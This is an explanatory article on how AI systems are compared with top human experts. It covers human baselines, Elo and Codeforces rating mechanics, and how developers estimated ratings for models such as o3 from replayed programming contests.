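# Comparing AI Systems with the Best Human Experts: Contest Ratings, Live Competitions and Mathematicians' Judgements

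## What it means to compare an AI system with the best humans

AI researchers, companies and journalists often describe how capable an AI system is by comparing it with the best humans in a field. The comparison can be based on a contest placing, a chess-style rating, a score on a test that specialists have also taken, or a leading mathematician's opinion of the system's work. Such comparisons have a long history in chess and Go, and since the early 2020s they have become a common way to report results in programming and mathematics.

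A typical claim dates from December 2024, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a model named o3 with an estimated rating of just over 2,700 on Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests. *o3, Oh My*, by thezvi, quotes a commentator who said this rating made o3 equivalent to the 175th best human competitive programmer in the world. Taken literally, this means that only 174 people were better than o3 at competitive programming.

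The evidence supported a narrower claim, because o3 had not entered the contests. OpenAI had run it on problems from past contests and estimated a rating from the results, and the commentator presumably then looked up where that rating would fall among the site's members. That ranking leaves out anyone who does not compete on Codeforces, including most professional programmers. OpenAI's own paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), makes the more careful claim that o3 would rank among the top 200 active participants and that the very best humans remained much stronger. A Codeforces user, di_z, complained at the time that nobody outside OpenAI knew which problems the model had solved, and proposed that it enter live contests.

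An OpenAI system beat every human finalist at the 2026 World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Any claim that an AI system outperforms the best humans still needs to specify which people it was compared with, on what task, under what conditions, and how the result was measured.

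### Why a test score needs a human reference

A score of 70% on a test means little unless we know how hard the test is. Most schoolchildren might get 95% on it, or a professor might get 30%. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) notes that specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A score of 70% on that test is therefore roughly expert level, and the leading models the paper cites score 85–88%.

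The same contest score can also mean different things in different years. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for secondary-school students, the gold-medal threshold was 438.3 points in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026 (Ginsburg, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). A score of 400 would have won gold only in 2026.

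The usual point of comparison is a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same test. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) write that machine learning researchers by convention consider a problem "solved" when the best system, working alone, passes a human baseline. They dislike this convention because it leaves out what a person and an AI system can do together, but most comparisons follow it.

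A human baseline is informative only if the people and the machine take the same test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want both to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to publish the human results with a measure of uncertainty and list any important differences in conditions, or explain why they have no human comparison. Romero and colleagues complain, however, that many baselines come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers.

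### Which humans

Even a carefully measured human baseline depends on which people took the test. Suppose an AI system scores 70 out of 100 on a test of problem solving, and the human results are as follows (all numbers are invented).

| Human standard | What the standard measures | Human score | AI system with 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | Median of a representative sample of adults | 30 | Passes |
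| Typical professional | Median of people who do such work for a living | 52 | Passes |
| Expert group | Average of a panel of recognised specialists | 66 | Passes |
| Top performer | The single best human | 84 | Fails |
| Everything humans have achieved together | Share of the problems that at least one person has ever solved | 97 | Fails |

"AI beats the experts" and "AI is well behind the best human" would both be accurate headlines about this result. The expert row also depends on whether we average the experts' individual scores or pool their answers. Specialists who average 66 individually might reach 90 together, since they would not all fail on the same problems. The AI system would then score below the panel, even though it beat the average of the panel's members.

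Researchers define human-level AI by comparing it with different groups of people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the percentage of them that it outperforms. An earlier Google DeepMind framework, the Levels of AGI, uses skilled adults for its upper levels. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, a "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

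The highest standard is the one Genewein and colleagues set for what they call artificial superintelligence. Such a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so across virtually all fields. The experts may use only technology available in 2010. Without a limit like this, they could always win by building a superintelligent machine and asking it for the answer.

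Real results differ from row to row much as the invented ones do. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) is a reasoning test adapted from a detective board game. Five human players averaged 1.43 on it, and the best of them scored 1.80. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, just above the average player but well below the best, while o3-pro, a later OpenAI model, scored 2.14, higher than all five. But the best of these five volunteers is far from a top performer as the table defines one, since the researchers estimate that this player is at about the 88th percentile of people. A larger sample would probably have included a higher score, which is one reason Burnell and colleagues prefer percentiles to the sample's best score.

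Romero and colleagues propose going further and replacing named groups with a measure of how rare success is in the whole world population. In the simplest version of their scale, the level is minus the base-10 logarithm of the share of people who succeed, so a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. Nobody has given these tests to a sample of the whole world, so the researchers use a language model to extrapolate from groups who did take them, such as the pupils in international school assessments. The errors were low where they could check one group against another, but this is weaker evidence for the top of the scale, where the best humans are and data on people is thinnest.

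### Matches against champions

Chess and Go avoided most of these difficulties, because each game had a few players whom everyone accepted as the best. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov had won their first match, in 1996, 4–2. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Lee was one of the strongest Go players of the previous decade and had expected to win easily.

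Beating a world champion was an accepted goal long before a machine could do it. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion, and the Deep Blue team collected the money in 1997. Such a match avoids several disputes about the result because both sides play by the same rules, at the same time and in public, and most positions are new, so a program cannot simply look up the answers. A win over a weaker player is less convincing. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in private in October 2015, but few Go players took that as proof that it could beat Lee Sedol.

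Most fields have no clear best human expert. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), researchers had language models and people predict which new ventures would do well, and several models clearly outperformed experienced managers and trained investors. The researchers compare the result to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, but say the analogy fails in one respect, because Kasparov was the undisputed best at chess and nobody knows who the world's best judge of business strategy is, or how to find out.

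Beating the champion is also a weaker achievement than outperforming every human every time. Deep Blue lost one of the six games in its match, and AlphaGo lost one of five. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists both systems at the "virtuoso" level, one below the top, in its table of the Levels of AGI.

### The Elo rating

A match yields a winner. To express how much better one player is than another, chess uses the Elo rating, which the physics professor and chess master Arpad Elo devised in the 1960s. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often each will beat the other:

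P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B. Lichess' *How Elo Ratings Actually Work* offers an easier way to understand the formula. Each player has a strength of 10^(R/400), and the two players divide the expected points in proportion to their strengths. A's share is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, and dividing the numerator and denominator by A's strength gives the formula above. In chess, a draw counts as half a win, so P is strictly the expected score per game, not the probability of winning.

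| A's lead in rating points | 10^((R_B − R_A)/400) | P(A beats B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 1/1.316 = 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 1/1.1 = 0.91 |

After a game, each player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between their actual and expected scores. A player rated 1683 has an expected score of 0.43 against one rated 1732. A win counts as 1, so with a constant of 24, the lower-rated player gains 24 × 0.57, or about 14 points, by winning.

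The formula also works in reverse, converting a match score into a rating difference. Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win over Kasparov corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, and AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee to about 240. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the matches were so short. Deep Blue and Kasparov were level before the last game in 1997, and if Kasparov had won it, the same calculation would have put Deep Blue about 58 points behind.

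Only the differences between ratings affect predictions, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change none of them. The 400 in the formula was chosen to keep the new ratings close to the ones American players already knew. Ratings can also become poor predictors without looking wrong. According to University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the international chess federation, FIDE, raised all ratings below 2000 in March 2024 because they had stopped matching results well. A player with 1000 points moved to 1400, and one with 1500 moved to 1700. The adjustment alone reduced the gap between them from 500 points to 300 and the stronger player's expected score from 0.95 to 0.85.

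Rating differences are also meaningful only among players linked by common opponents. If two groups never play each other, nothing keeps their ratings on the same scale. Ratings on the website Chess.com run more than 200 points above FIDE's, so a 2700 rating reflects different strength on each. The University at Buffalo material puts the best chess programs above 3600, while only 13 humans have ever passed 2800, and an 800-point lead means an expected score of 0.99. These programs are certainly far stronger than any human, but they now play almost entirely against other programs, so the exact size of their lead is uncertain.

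### Programming contests and other kinds of evidence

A programming contest gives all entrants the same few problems and a fixed time. For each problem, an entrant writes a program, and the organisers' computer runs it on test inputs that the entrant has not seen. The program must produce correct output within set limits on running time and memory. At the IOI in 2024, contestants had ten hours for six problems and could submit up to 50 attempts at each, with partial credit for solving easier versions. Codeforces gives more points for solutions submitted sooner. Contests rank entrants by their total points, and Codeforces turns these rankings into ratings by extending Elo's idea from two players to a whole field.

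Some contests have no single right answer. The AtCoder finals have an algorithmic division, where entrants must find efficient exact solutions, and a heuristic division, where they compete for the best result on an open-ended task, as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* explains.

These contests are convenient for testing AI systems because they have automatic marking and many strong human contestants. Researchers use them in two ways. In a replayed contest, an AI system attempts the problems after the contest has ended, and the researchers insert its score into the human standings. OpenAI arrived at o3's rating this way. In a live contest, the system works on the problems at the same time as the human contestants, or at least before any solutions are public, so the solutions cannot have been in its training data.

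In mathematics, competitions and specially written tests that people have also taken provide similar evidence. Mathematical research is harder to score. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, but mathematicians must judge whether the result is important or whether a good mathematician would have found it easily. Work that takes a skilled person hours or days, such as a software project or a research experiment, seldom has a recognised champion, so evaluators hire groups of experts and give them the same task as the AI system.

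## How Codeforces ratings work and how an AI system is given one

Codeforces rates people who enter its live contests. Researchers who test an AI system on past problems must calculate its rating themselves, using the site's formula and the human contestants' ratings. Their calculation is simpler than the official one. The simplifications make little difference for a system in the middle of a large field, but they can change the rating of a system near the top by hundreds of points.

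### How the site updates a rating

The site's creator, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, published the full method in *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015). It adds up the two-player formula's predictions over the whole field to get each contestant's expected rank, which Codeforces calls the seed:

expected rank = 1 + Σ P(rival finishes above the contestant)

The sum covers every rival in the contest, and 1 is added because a contestant with nobody ahead ranks first. Before Codeforces Round 318, the user tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected rank of about 1.7, so on average 0.7 rivals should have finished ahead. Petr, rated 3029, had an expected rank of about 10.7 and, by the formula, a 6% chance of beating tourist. That chance contributed only 0.06 of the 0.7, and the other rivals' small chances made up the rest.

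Expected rank is therefore different from a contestant's position in the list of ratings. A commenter on MikeMirzayanov's original 2010 description gave the extreme case of a top player rated 3000, who should almost certainly win against people rated 1000 but has an expected rank close to the middle of the field against people rated 2999.

After the contest, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of each contestant's expected and actual ranks, √(expected × actual), which is closer to the better rank than an ordinary average would be. It then finds the rating that would have given the contestant this mean as their expected rank, and moves their current rating halfway towards it.

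Suppose a contestant rated 2700 faces four rivals rated 3000, 2800, 2600 and 2400. The contestant's expected rank is exactly 3, since the rivals are evenly spread around 2700. If the contestant finishes second, the geometric mean of the expected and actual ranks is √(3 × 2), or about 2.45. A rating of about 2836 would give an expected rank of 2.45, so the contestant's rating rises by half the 136-point difference, to 2768. Because the formula averages the two ranks and then moves the rating only halfway, the latest contest counts for only about a quarter of the new rating.

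The last step corrects for rating inflation. Codeforces shifts all the rating changes by the same amount so that the average participant loses one point. If a group of the highest-rated participants has still gained points in total, the site takes up to 10 more points from everyone. The method also has to pass two checks for any contestant who starts with a lower rating than a rival. If the contestant finishes below the rival, they cannot end up with a higher rating. If they finish above the rival, their rating change must be at least as favourable as the rival's. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, according to *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021).

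### Divisions and the human scale

Codeforces runs different contests for people of different strengths. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, list the main types:

| Contest type | Ratings it is meant for | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Division 4 | Up to 1400 | Simple programs and standard algorithms |
| Division 3 | Up to 1600 | Slightly harder, still mostly standard |
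| Division 2 | Up to 1900, sometimes 2100 | Often need a creative trick |
| Educational | Up to 2100 | Textbook techniques |
| Division 1 | 1900 and above | Original ideas and tight limits on running time |
| Divisions 1 and 2 combined | Everyone | Mixed |

Members also earn titles. Expert starts at 1600, Candidate Master at 1900, Master at 2100, Grandmaster at 2400 and Legendary Grandmaster at 3000.

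Most members are well below these levels. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* puts a rating of 1258 at the 62nd percentile, 1673 at the 89th, 2214 at the 98th and 2724 at the 99.8th. These percentiles depend on which accounts are counted. A rating of 2092 is in the top 4% by OpenAI's figures, while Zheng, Cheng and colleagues put 2116 in the top 1.5%. The second list was probably longer and included more weak or occasional contestants. If o3's 2724 was both 175th and at the 99.8th percentile, OpenAI's list had roughly 90,000 people, whereas *LiveCodeBench Pro* gives the active community as about 170,000.

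A low displayed rating can belong to a good programmer who has entered only one or two contests. Beginners on Codeforces used to start at 1500 and usually saw their rating fall, which tempted some to open a new account. Under the change that MikeMirzayanov announced, Codeforces shows a new account's rating as 0 but uses 1400 in its calculations. The displayed rating gets bonuses of 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50 points over the first six contests, on top of the ordinary gains and losses, until the two numbers agree.

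Very few people have ratings near the top of the scale. In May 2026, the top ten displayed on Codeforces ranged from Benq at 3792 to turmax at 3345, with tourist sixth at 3473. AI developers use such lists to convert an estimated rating into a rank among humans. The Chinese company DeepSeek ranked a model 23rd this way in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The rating of 3471 it later reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) would have been seventh on the May list.

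### Problem ratings

Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants. When it introduced problem ratings, Codeforces explained that a contestant whose rating equals a problem's should solve it about half the time in a typical round. When the ratings differ, the two-player formula gives the chance of solving it, with the problem as the opponent. Only results from the contest count toward a problem's rating, not solutions that people submit later for practice.

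These ratings are rough. In *Setting problem difficulties* (2020), the user tem_shett objected that the hardest problems in Division 3 are rated too high, citing a last problem rated 2600. Nobody near that level competes officially in Division 3, so the figure is an extrapolation. A commenter on the Codeforces announcement described a problem that deserved about 1500 but was rated 2500 because most teams had not bothered to read its long statement. In OpenAI's own test set, the last problem of a December 2023 round is rated 1900, far below the 3500 of the problem before it, yet o3 failed it in all 1,162 attempts.

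Even so, problem ratings offer a way to rate an AI system without placing it in any contest. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues record which problems a model solves and look for the rating r that maximises

Σ ln P(observed result on each problem) − (r − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first part favours ratings that make the model's successes and failures likely. The second part is a prior that pulls the estimated rating towards μ, a value the researchers choose in advance, and the pull is stronger when σ is smaller.

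Unlike a simple success rate, the method accounts for how hard the problems are. One OpenAI model solved 75% of the problems that used a technique called two pointers and only 37% of those that used segment trees, a data structure. But the segment-tree problems were much harder, with an average rating of 2629 against 1777, so the model's estimated rating was higher on them (2495) than on the two-pointers problems (1923).

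### Turning an AI system's solutions into a placing

The more common method uses the system's placings in replayed contests. Speed is hard to compare fairly, because humans score higher for solving a problem sooner and a computer can work on all the problems in parallel. OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the humans who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues object that some other reports in effect assume infinite typing speed, which they think adds 200–300 points. Their own method avoids this by ignoring speed.

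Failed attempts also affect the rating. OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, measured how much the order of submissions can change a model's rating. They generated several solutions to each problem, then compared the model's rating if it submitted a correct one first with its rating if it submitted all the wrong ones first. The largest difference in a single contest was 394 points, but the difference was usually much smaller. For one model, it averaged 17 points with the fewest solutions per problem, rising to 70 with the most.

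Running the same model again can change the result just as much. Another model in the study averaged 1832 over eight contests in its first run, 1503 in its second and 1483 in its third. Ratings from single contests vary even more. One model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) earned more than 2600 in one round, but solved nothing in another and got less than 1000. That paper sensibly averages over 51 contests.

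The effect of the choice of division is harder to remove by averaging. In *When Elo Lies*, DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. But the ten models that *LiveCodeBench Pro* compares by division did better in the easy divisions, averaging 1422 in Division 4 and 1146 in Division 2. The two studies used different methods and mostly different models, so they need not agree, but the Division 4 results in *When Elo Lies* still look suspicious. Two of its models have exactly the same Division 4 rating, 1500.5, which suggests that the number reflects the limits of the calculation rather than either model's performance.

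### From a placing to a rating

An AI system without an account has no old rating to combine with its placing, so the geometric mean and the half step both drop out. Researchers simply ask which rating fits the placing. The equation most of them use comes from CodeElo, a 2025 benchmark built on Codeforces problems. If the system takes place m after joining n humans with ratings R_i, its rating r is the solution of

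m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − R_i)/400))

Each term is the probability that one human beats the system, so the sum is the expected number of humans ahead of it. The equation sets this sum equal to the system's rank, m, but a system in second place has only one human ahead of it. The equation omits the "1 +" in Codeforces' expected rank. Zheng, Dong and colleagues and *Nemotron-Cascade* both follow CodeElo. *Solvita* (2026) also sets the expected number of humans ahead equal to the rank, though it distinguishes its estimate from an official account rating.

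OpenAI instead looked for the rating that makes the observed placings most likely. Its paper does not spell out every step, but the natural reading treats each human in a contest as a separate opponent:

L(r) = Π P(human beats system) × Π P(system beats human)

The first product covers the humans who finished ahead of the system, and the second covers those who finished behind. The formula for P in OpenAI's appendix lacks the "1 +" in its denominator. This is surely a misprint, because the formula as printed would give any favourite a probability above 1, so the calculations here use the standard form.

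Setting the derivative of log L to zero shows that, at the maximum, the expected number of humans ahead equals the actual number, m − 1. For a single contest, OpenAI's method therefore gives the same rating as a calculation from Codeforces' expected rank. With several contests, OpenAI averages so that those with more participants do not count for more. OpenAI also checked that the method recovers human contestants' known ratings from their results.

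### A worked example

Take the four humans from before, rated 3000, 2800, 2600 and 2400, and suppose an AI system finishes second. With Codeforces' expected rank, the four probabilities of finishing ahead of the system must add up to 1. A rating of 2958 does this:

| Human's rating | P(human beats a system rated 2958) | P(human beats a system rated 2700) |
|---|---|---|
| 3000 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 2800 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
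| 2600 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 2400 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 2.00 |

CodeElo's equation requires a sum of 2, which gives 2700. The same result in the same contest therefore produces ratings 258 points apart. Here are the ratings for every possible placing:

| AI system's place | Codeforces' expected rank | CodeElo's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | No finite rating | 2958 |
| 2nd | 2958 | 2700 |
| 3rd | 2700 | 2442 |
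| 4th | 2442 | No finite rating |
| 5th | No finite rating | No solution |

A system that beats two of the four humans and loses to the other two finishes third, so its rating should be in the middle of the group, whose average is 2700. CodeElo's equation gives 2442. This is too low because the equation treats every system as if it had finished one place lower than it did.

In a large contest, one place usually makes almost no difference to the rating. If 1,000 humans are all rated 2000, a system in 500th place gets 2001 from the first convention and 2000 from the second. The difference is about 18 points in tenth place and about 120 in second place, where the first convention gives 3200 and the second 3079. It grows near the top because the formula works with odds, which barely change when the number of humans ahead falls from 500 to 499 but double when it falls from two to one. CodeElo's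 equation is therefore a good approximation for a model in the middle of a large field.

### What happens at first place

If the AI system wins the small contest, nobody is ahead of it, so the four probabilities have to add up to zero, which no finite rating achieves. OpenAI's likelihood has the same problem. The higher the system's rating, the more likely it is to beat all four humans, so the likelihood never reaches a maximum. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) gives the general condition for such ratings to exist, which is that a chain of victories must lead from every player to every other. Here no chain leads to the AI system, because nobody has beaten it.

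CodeElo's equation gives the winning system a rating of 2958, even though it has just beaten a human rated 3000. The system would get the same rating if it won a hundred such contests in a row, because CodeElo averages the ratings from each contest. For a system that always wins, the estimate therefore depends only on who else entered.

The official method avoids this because it uses the contestant's old rating. A human rated 2700 who won the same contest would have an expected rank of 3 and an actual rank of 1. The geometric mean of the two is √3, or about 1.73, and the rating with that expected rank is 3043. The winner's rating would move half way towards it, to about 2872. A winner's geometric mean is always above 1 because expected rank is always above 1, however strong the contestant.

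Combining contests helps if the system sometimes loses. Suppose it comes first in one contest and second in another against the same four humans. The likelihood method, applied to both contests together, gives a rating of 3135, which is finite only because the system lost to one human in one contest. Averaging the two CodeElo ratings gives 2829.

Using a prior also gives a finite rating, but that rating depends partly on the prior the researchers choose. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) rates a system from the problems it solves, using a prior centred on 3100 with a spread of 500. The same prior gives the AI system that won the four-human contest a rating of about 3351. Moving the prior's centre to 2700 lowers that rating to about 3210.

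The real estimates in that paper also become less precise near the top. A model that solved 80% of 73 Codeforces problems got a rating of 2851, with a 95% interval from 2716 to 2974. With a method for choosing among many candidate solutions, it solved 96% and reached 3256, with a wider interval from 3049 to 3655. The interval is wider partly because the second estimate used one final answer per problem instead of 20 samples, and partly because most of the problems had become too easy to give much information about the system's strength.

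### Why AI companies adopted the scale

Codeforces is a practical test partly because programming problems are "objectively gradable" (*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*), so a company can mark thousands of solutions without asking anyone's opinion. The marking is also unusually strict. According to Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, experienced testers try to write faulty programs that pass, and contestants can submit inputs that break other people's solutions. Any input that succeeds is added to the final tests.

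The site also publishes new problems regularly, which reduces the risk of contamination. Zheng, Dong and colleagues collected 571 problems from 79 contests held between February and September 2025. Because so many people have ratings, a company can convert its system's result into a percentile or title that outsiders understand. A rating also has no fixed maximum, so it could in principle keep rising after a system has answered every question on an ordinary test correctly.

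That last advantage weakens most once a system finishes first. Its placings then give either no finite rating or one that depends on a convention. Using problem ratings does not solve this, because they also have a ceiling. The highest in OpenAI's test set is 3500, and ten problems share it, probably because the site's scale stops there. A system that already solves all ten could improve a great deal without the test detecting it.

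The large number of human contestants also helps less, because only a few can still beat the system and the rest affect the calculation through tiny probabilities that are hard to check. In the example with 1,000 humans rated 2000, the rating of 3200 for second place depends on the formula giving someone rated 1,200 points below the system a one in a thousand chance of beating it. If the actual chance were one in five hundred, a system rated 3200 would have two humans ahead of it on average, and second place would imply a rating above 3200.

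Automatic grading works as well for a winner as for anyone else, and new problems still protect against contamination. However, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that three models' ratings fell sharply in the most recent rounds they tested. They suggest that problem setters may have begun choosing problems that AI systems fail to solve, to limit cheating by human contestants. If so, ratings from newer and older contests are not quite comparable, even for the same model. Human ratings also become less reliable if some contestants have secretly used AI.

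## AI ratings estimated from past Codeforces contests

Published estimates of AI systems' Codeforces ratings rose from 1238 in 2022, below the Expert title, to 3471 in September 2026, level with the ten highest-rated people on the site. All the estimates in the table use problems from past contests, but the developers kept changing the test conditions, so the direction of progress is clearer than its exact size.

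| System | Year | Estimated rating | Programs per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 2022 | 1238 | Up to a million written, ten submitted |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 808 | Up to ten submitted |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 1258 | Up to ten submitted |
| o1 | 2024 | 1673 | Up to ten submitted |
| o1-ioi | 2024 | 2214 | Many written, the most promising submitted |
| o3 (early version) | 2024 | 2724 | 1,162 written, ten submitted |
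| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2026 | 3455 | One attempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 3206 | 32 written, ten submitted at random |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2026 | 3471 | Probably as for V4 Pro |

### From AlphaCode to o3

DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million candidate programs for each problem, then used a hand-designed procedure to choose ten to submit. This brought it to roughly the level of an average contestant. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI's paper on o3 and its predecessors.

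Two years after AlphaCode, GPT-4o was rated 430 points lower. It was far more capable in general, but it answered without reasoning at length first and, unlike AlphaCode, did not choose from a million candidate programs. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train models that work through a problem step by step before answering. The first of these, o1-preview, was rated 1258, and o1 was rated 1673.

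The rating of o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming, depended greatly on how its submissions were chosen. It was 1807 without selection and 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the example tests printed with each problem. It reached 2214 when OpenAI also had the model write extra test inputs, ran the candidate programs on them and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. OpenAI then scored the groups and submitted programs from the best ones. Grouping helps because correct programs usually give the same outputs, while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways. Selection added 407 points in total without changing the model, almost as much as the 415-point difference between o1-preview and o1.

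OpenAI presents o3 as a system that no longer needs such hand-designed procedures. The model had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of its faster candidate solution. But its rating still relied on choosing among many programs.

### How OpenAI rated o3

OpenAI tested an early version of o3 on 12 contests held between December 2023 and August 2024, after the model's training data ends. It also used a text-similarity search to confirm that the model had not seen the problems in training. OpenAI submitted some solutions to the hardest problems to Codeforces to check that its own grading matched the site's.

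For each of the 102 problems, o3 wrote 1,162 programs. A learned scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI submitted the top ten. The paper lists how many of the 1,162 programs were correct for each problem, and how likely ten random ones were to include a correct one. Adding up these figures shows how much the sampling and ranking contributed:

| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
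|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | About 46 |
| Ten, chosen at random | About 62 |
| Ten, chosen by the learned ranking | 73 |
| All 1,162 | 79 |

The rating of 2724 belongs to the third row. A single program from o3 would have solved fewer than half of the problems.

The ranking was very good at picking out correct programs. For one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the ranking put one of them first. The top-ranked program was correct for 62 of the 73 problems that o3 solved, so allowing ten submissions instead of one added only 11 problems. Most of the benefit came from writing a thousand programs and choosing well among them.

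OpenAI's test was also slightly more lenient than a real contest. During a contest, people see only whether their program passes a set of preliminary tests, and Codeforces runs the full tests afterwards, when it is too late to fix a mistake. But if one of o3's programs failed the full tests, OpenAI tried the next one. OpenAI argues that this made little difference, because the preliminary tests in Division 1 are usually strong and o3 seldom needed a second try. The per-problem results support this, since only 11 of the 73 solved problems involved a failed submission.

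### Uneven skill

As one would expect, o3 did worse on harder problems:

| Problem rating | Solved by o3 |
|---|---|
| Below 2000 | 37 of 38 |
| 2000–2400 | 20 of 22 |
| 2500–2900 | 13 of 18 |
| 3000 and above | 3 of 24 |

The only failure below 2000 was the oddly rated last problem of the December 2023 round. More surprisingly, in a March 2024 contest o3 failed problem 1943B, rated 2000, but solved another rated 2800. Only one of its 1,162 programs for 1943B was correct, and the ranking did not pick it. The rating formula implies that a person rated 2724 would fail a problem of that difficulty only about 1.5% of the time. In another contest, o3 solved 1984H, rated 3300, on its fourth submission. It also solved a problem rated 3400.

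A few surprises like these are normal among 102 problems. A person rated 2724 should also solve one or two of the 24 hardest, so three is not far from what we would expect. The numbers of correct programs are better evidence that o3's skill was uneven. Only 116 of its 1,162 programs for a problem rated 1300 were correct, compared with 1,059 for one rated 2700, so a problem's difficulty for people was evidently only a rough guide to its difficulty for o3.

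*LiveCodeBench Pro*, by Zheng and colleagues, examines where such differences come from. Medallists from international programming olympiads labelled 584 problems by the techniques and kind of thinking they require. Some problems mainly test knowledge. In one example, contestants must find how many characters have to change for one string to appear inside another, which is easy for anyone who recognises that the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique, applies. Other problems depend on an observation. In a game where two players take turns repainting pairs of cells, contestants have to work out small cases and notice that the results eventually repeat every 34 cells, after which the program takes about 20 lines.

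The models did best on problems that need standard techniques or systematic derivation. Most were rated below 1500 on problems that depend on an unexpected observation. o4-mini-high, the best model in the study, exceeded grandmaster level only in combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees. Its rating fell to about 1500 on interactive problems, in which the contestant's program exchanges messages with the judge's. OpenAI had left one contest out of o3's test because it included an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade. This omission may have helped o3 a little.

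Human ratings varied less across problem types than these models' ratings did, so a single number describes a person's skill better. Knowing that a human contestant is rated 2100, one can make a fair guess at how they will do on greedy or graph problems, but the same guess about o4-mini-high would often have been wrong.

The medallists also reviewed, line by line, 125 failed submissions from o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and 125 from people with similar ratings. The model's failures came mostly from wrong ideas, and it was relatively good at turning an idea into working code. It also often submitted programs that failed the examples in the problem statement, which a careful human contestant would have run before submitting.

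The study's best-known result is that, in the first half of 2025, every model scored 0% on problems rated above 3000 with one attempt per problem and no tools. The model o3 had already solved three such problems when it generated 1,162 programs for each. Both this result and the study's conclusion that AI remained well below human grandmasters are now completely out of date because of later progress. By the rating formula, a system rated 3471 should solve a problem rated 3000 about 94% of the time. The detailed diagnosis of errors may be less dated, but it describes o3-mini, and there is little reason to assume that the much stronger systems of late 2026 fail in the same ways.

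### Did speed explain o3's rating?

Shortly after OpenAI announced o3, the Codeforces user raoxj argued that the model's rating might reflect speed more than reasoning. A Codeforces problem solved in the last minute of a three-hour contest earns only about 52% of its full points, and people usually solve their hardest problems late in the contest. A system that answers immediately would get full points for everything it solved, so it could match a strong human's score while solving easier problems.

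To see how large this effect could be, raoxj looked at eight recent contests and found, for each, the score of the contestant whose performance was closest to 2727, the rating OpenAI had announced. raoxj then asked how far through the problems a very fast solver would have to get to match that score, assuming it worked in order, got each problem right on the first try and submitted it within the first minute.

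In Codeforces Round 990, for example, the target was 2,492 points. raoxj's figures imply that the first two problems were worth 1,250 points together and the third was worth 1,500. A fast solver would therefore need to solve the first two and average 83% of the points on the third. The second problem was rated 1600 and the third 2100, both far below 2727.

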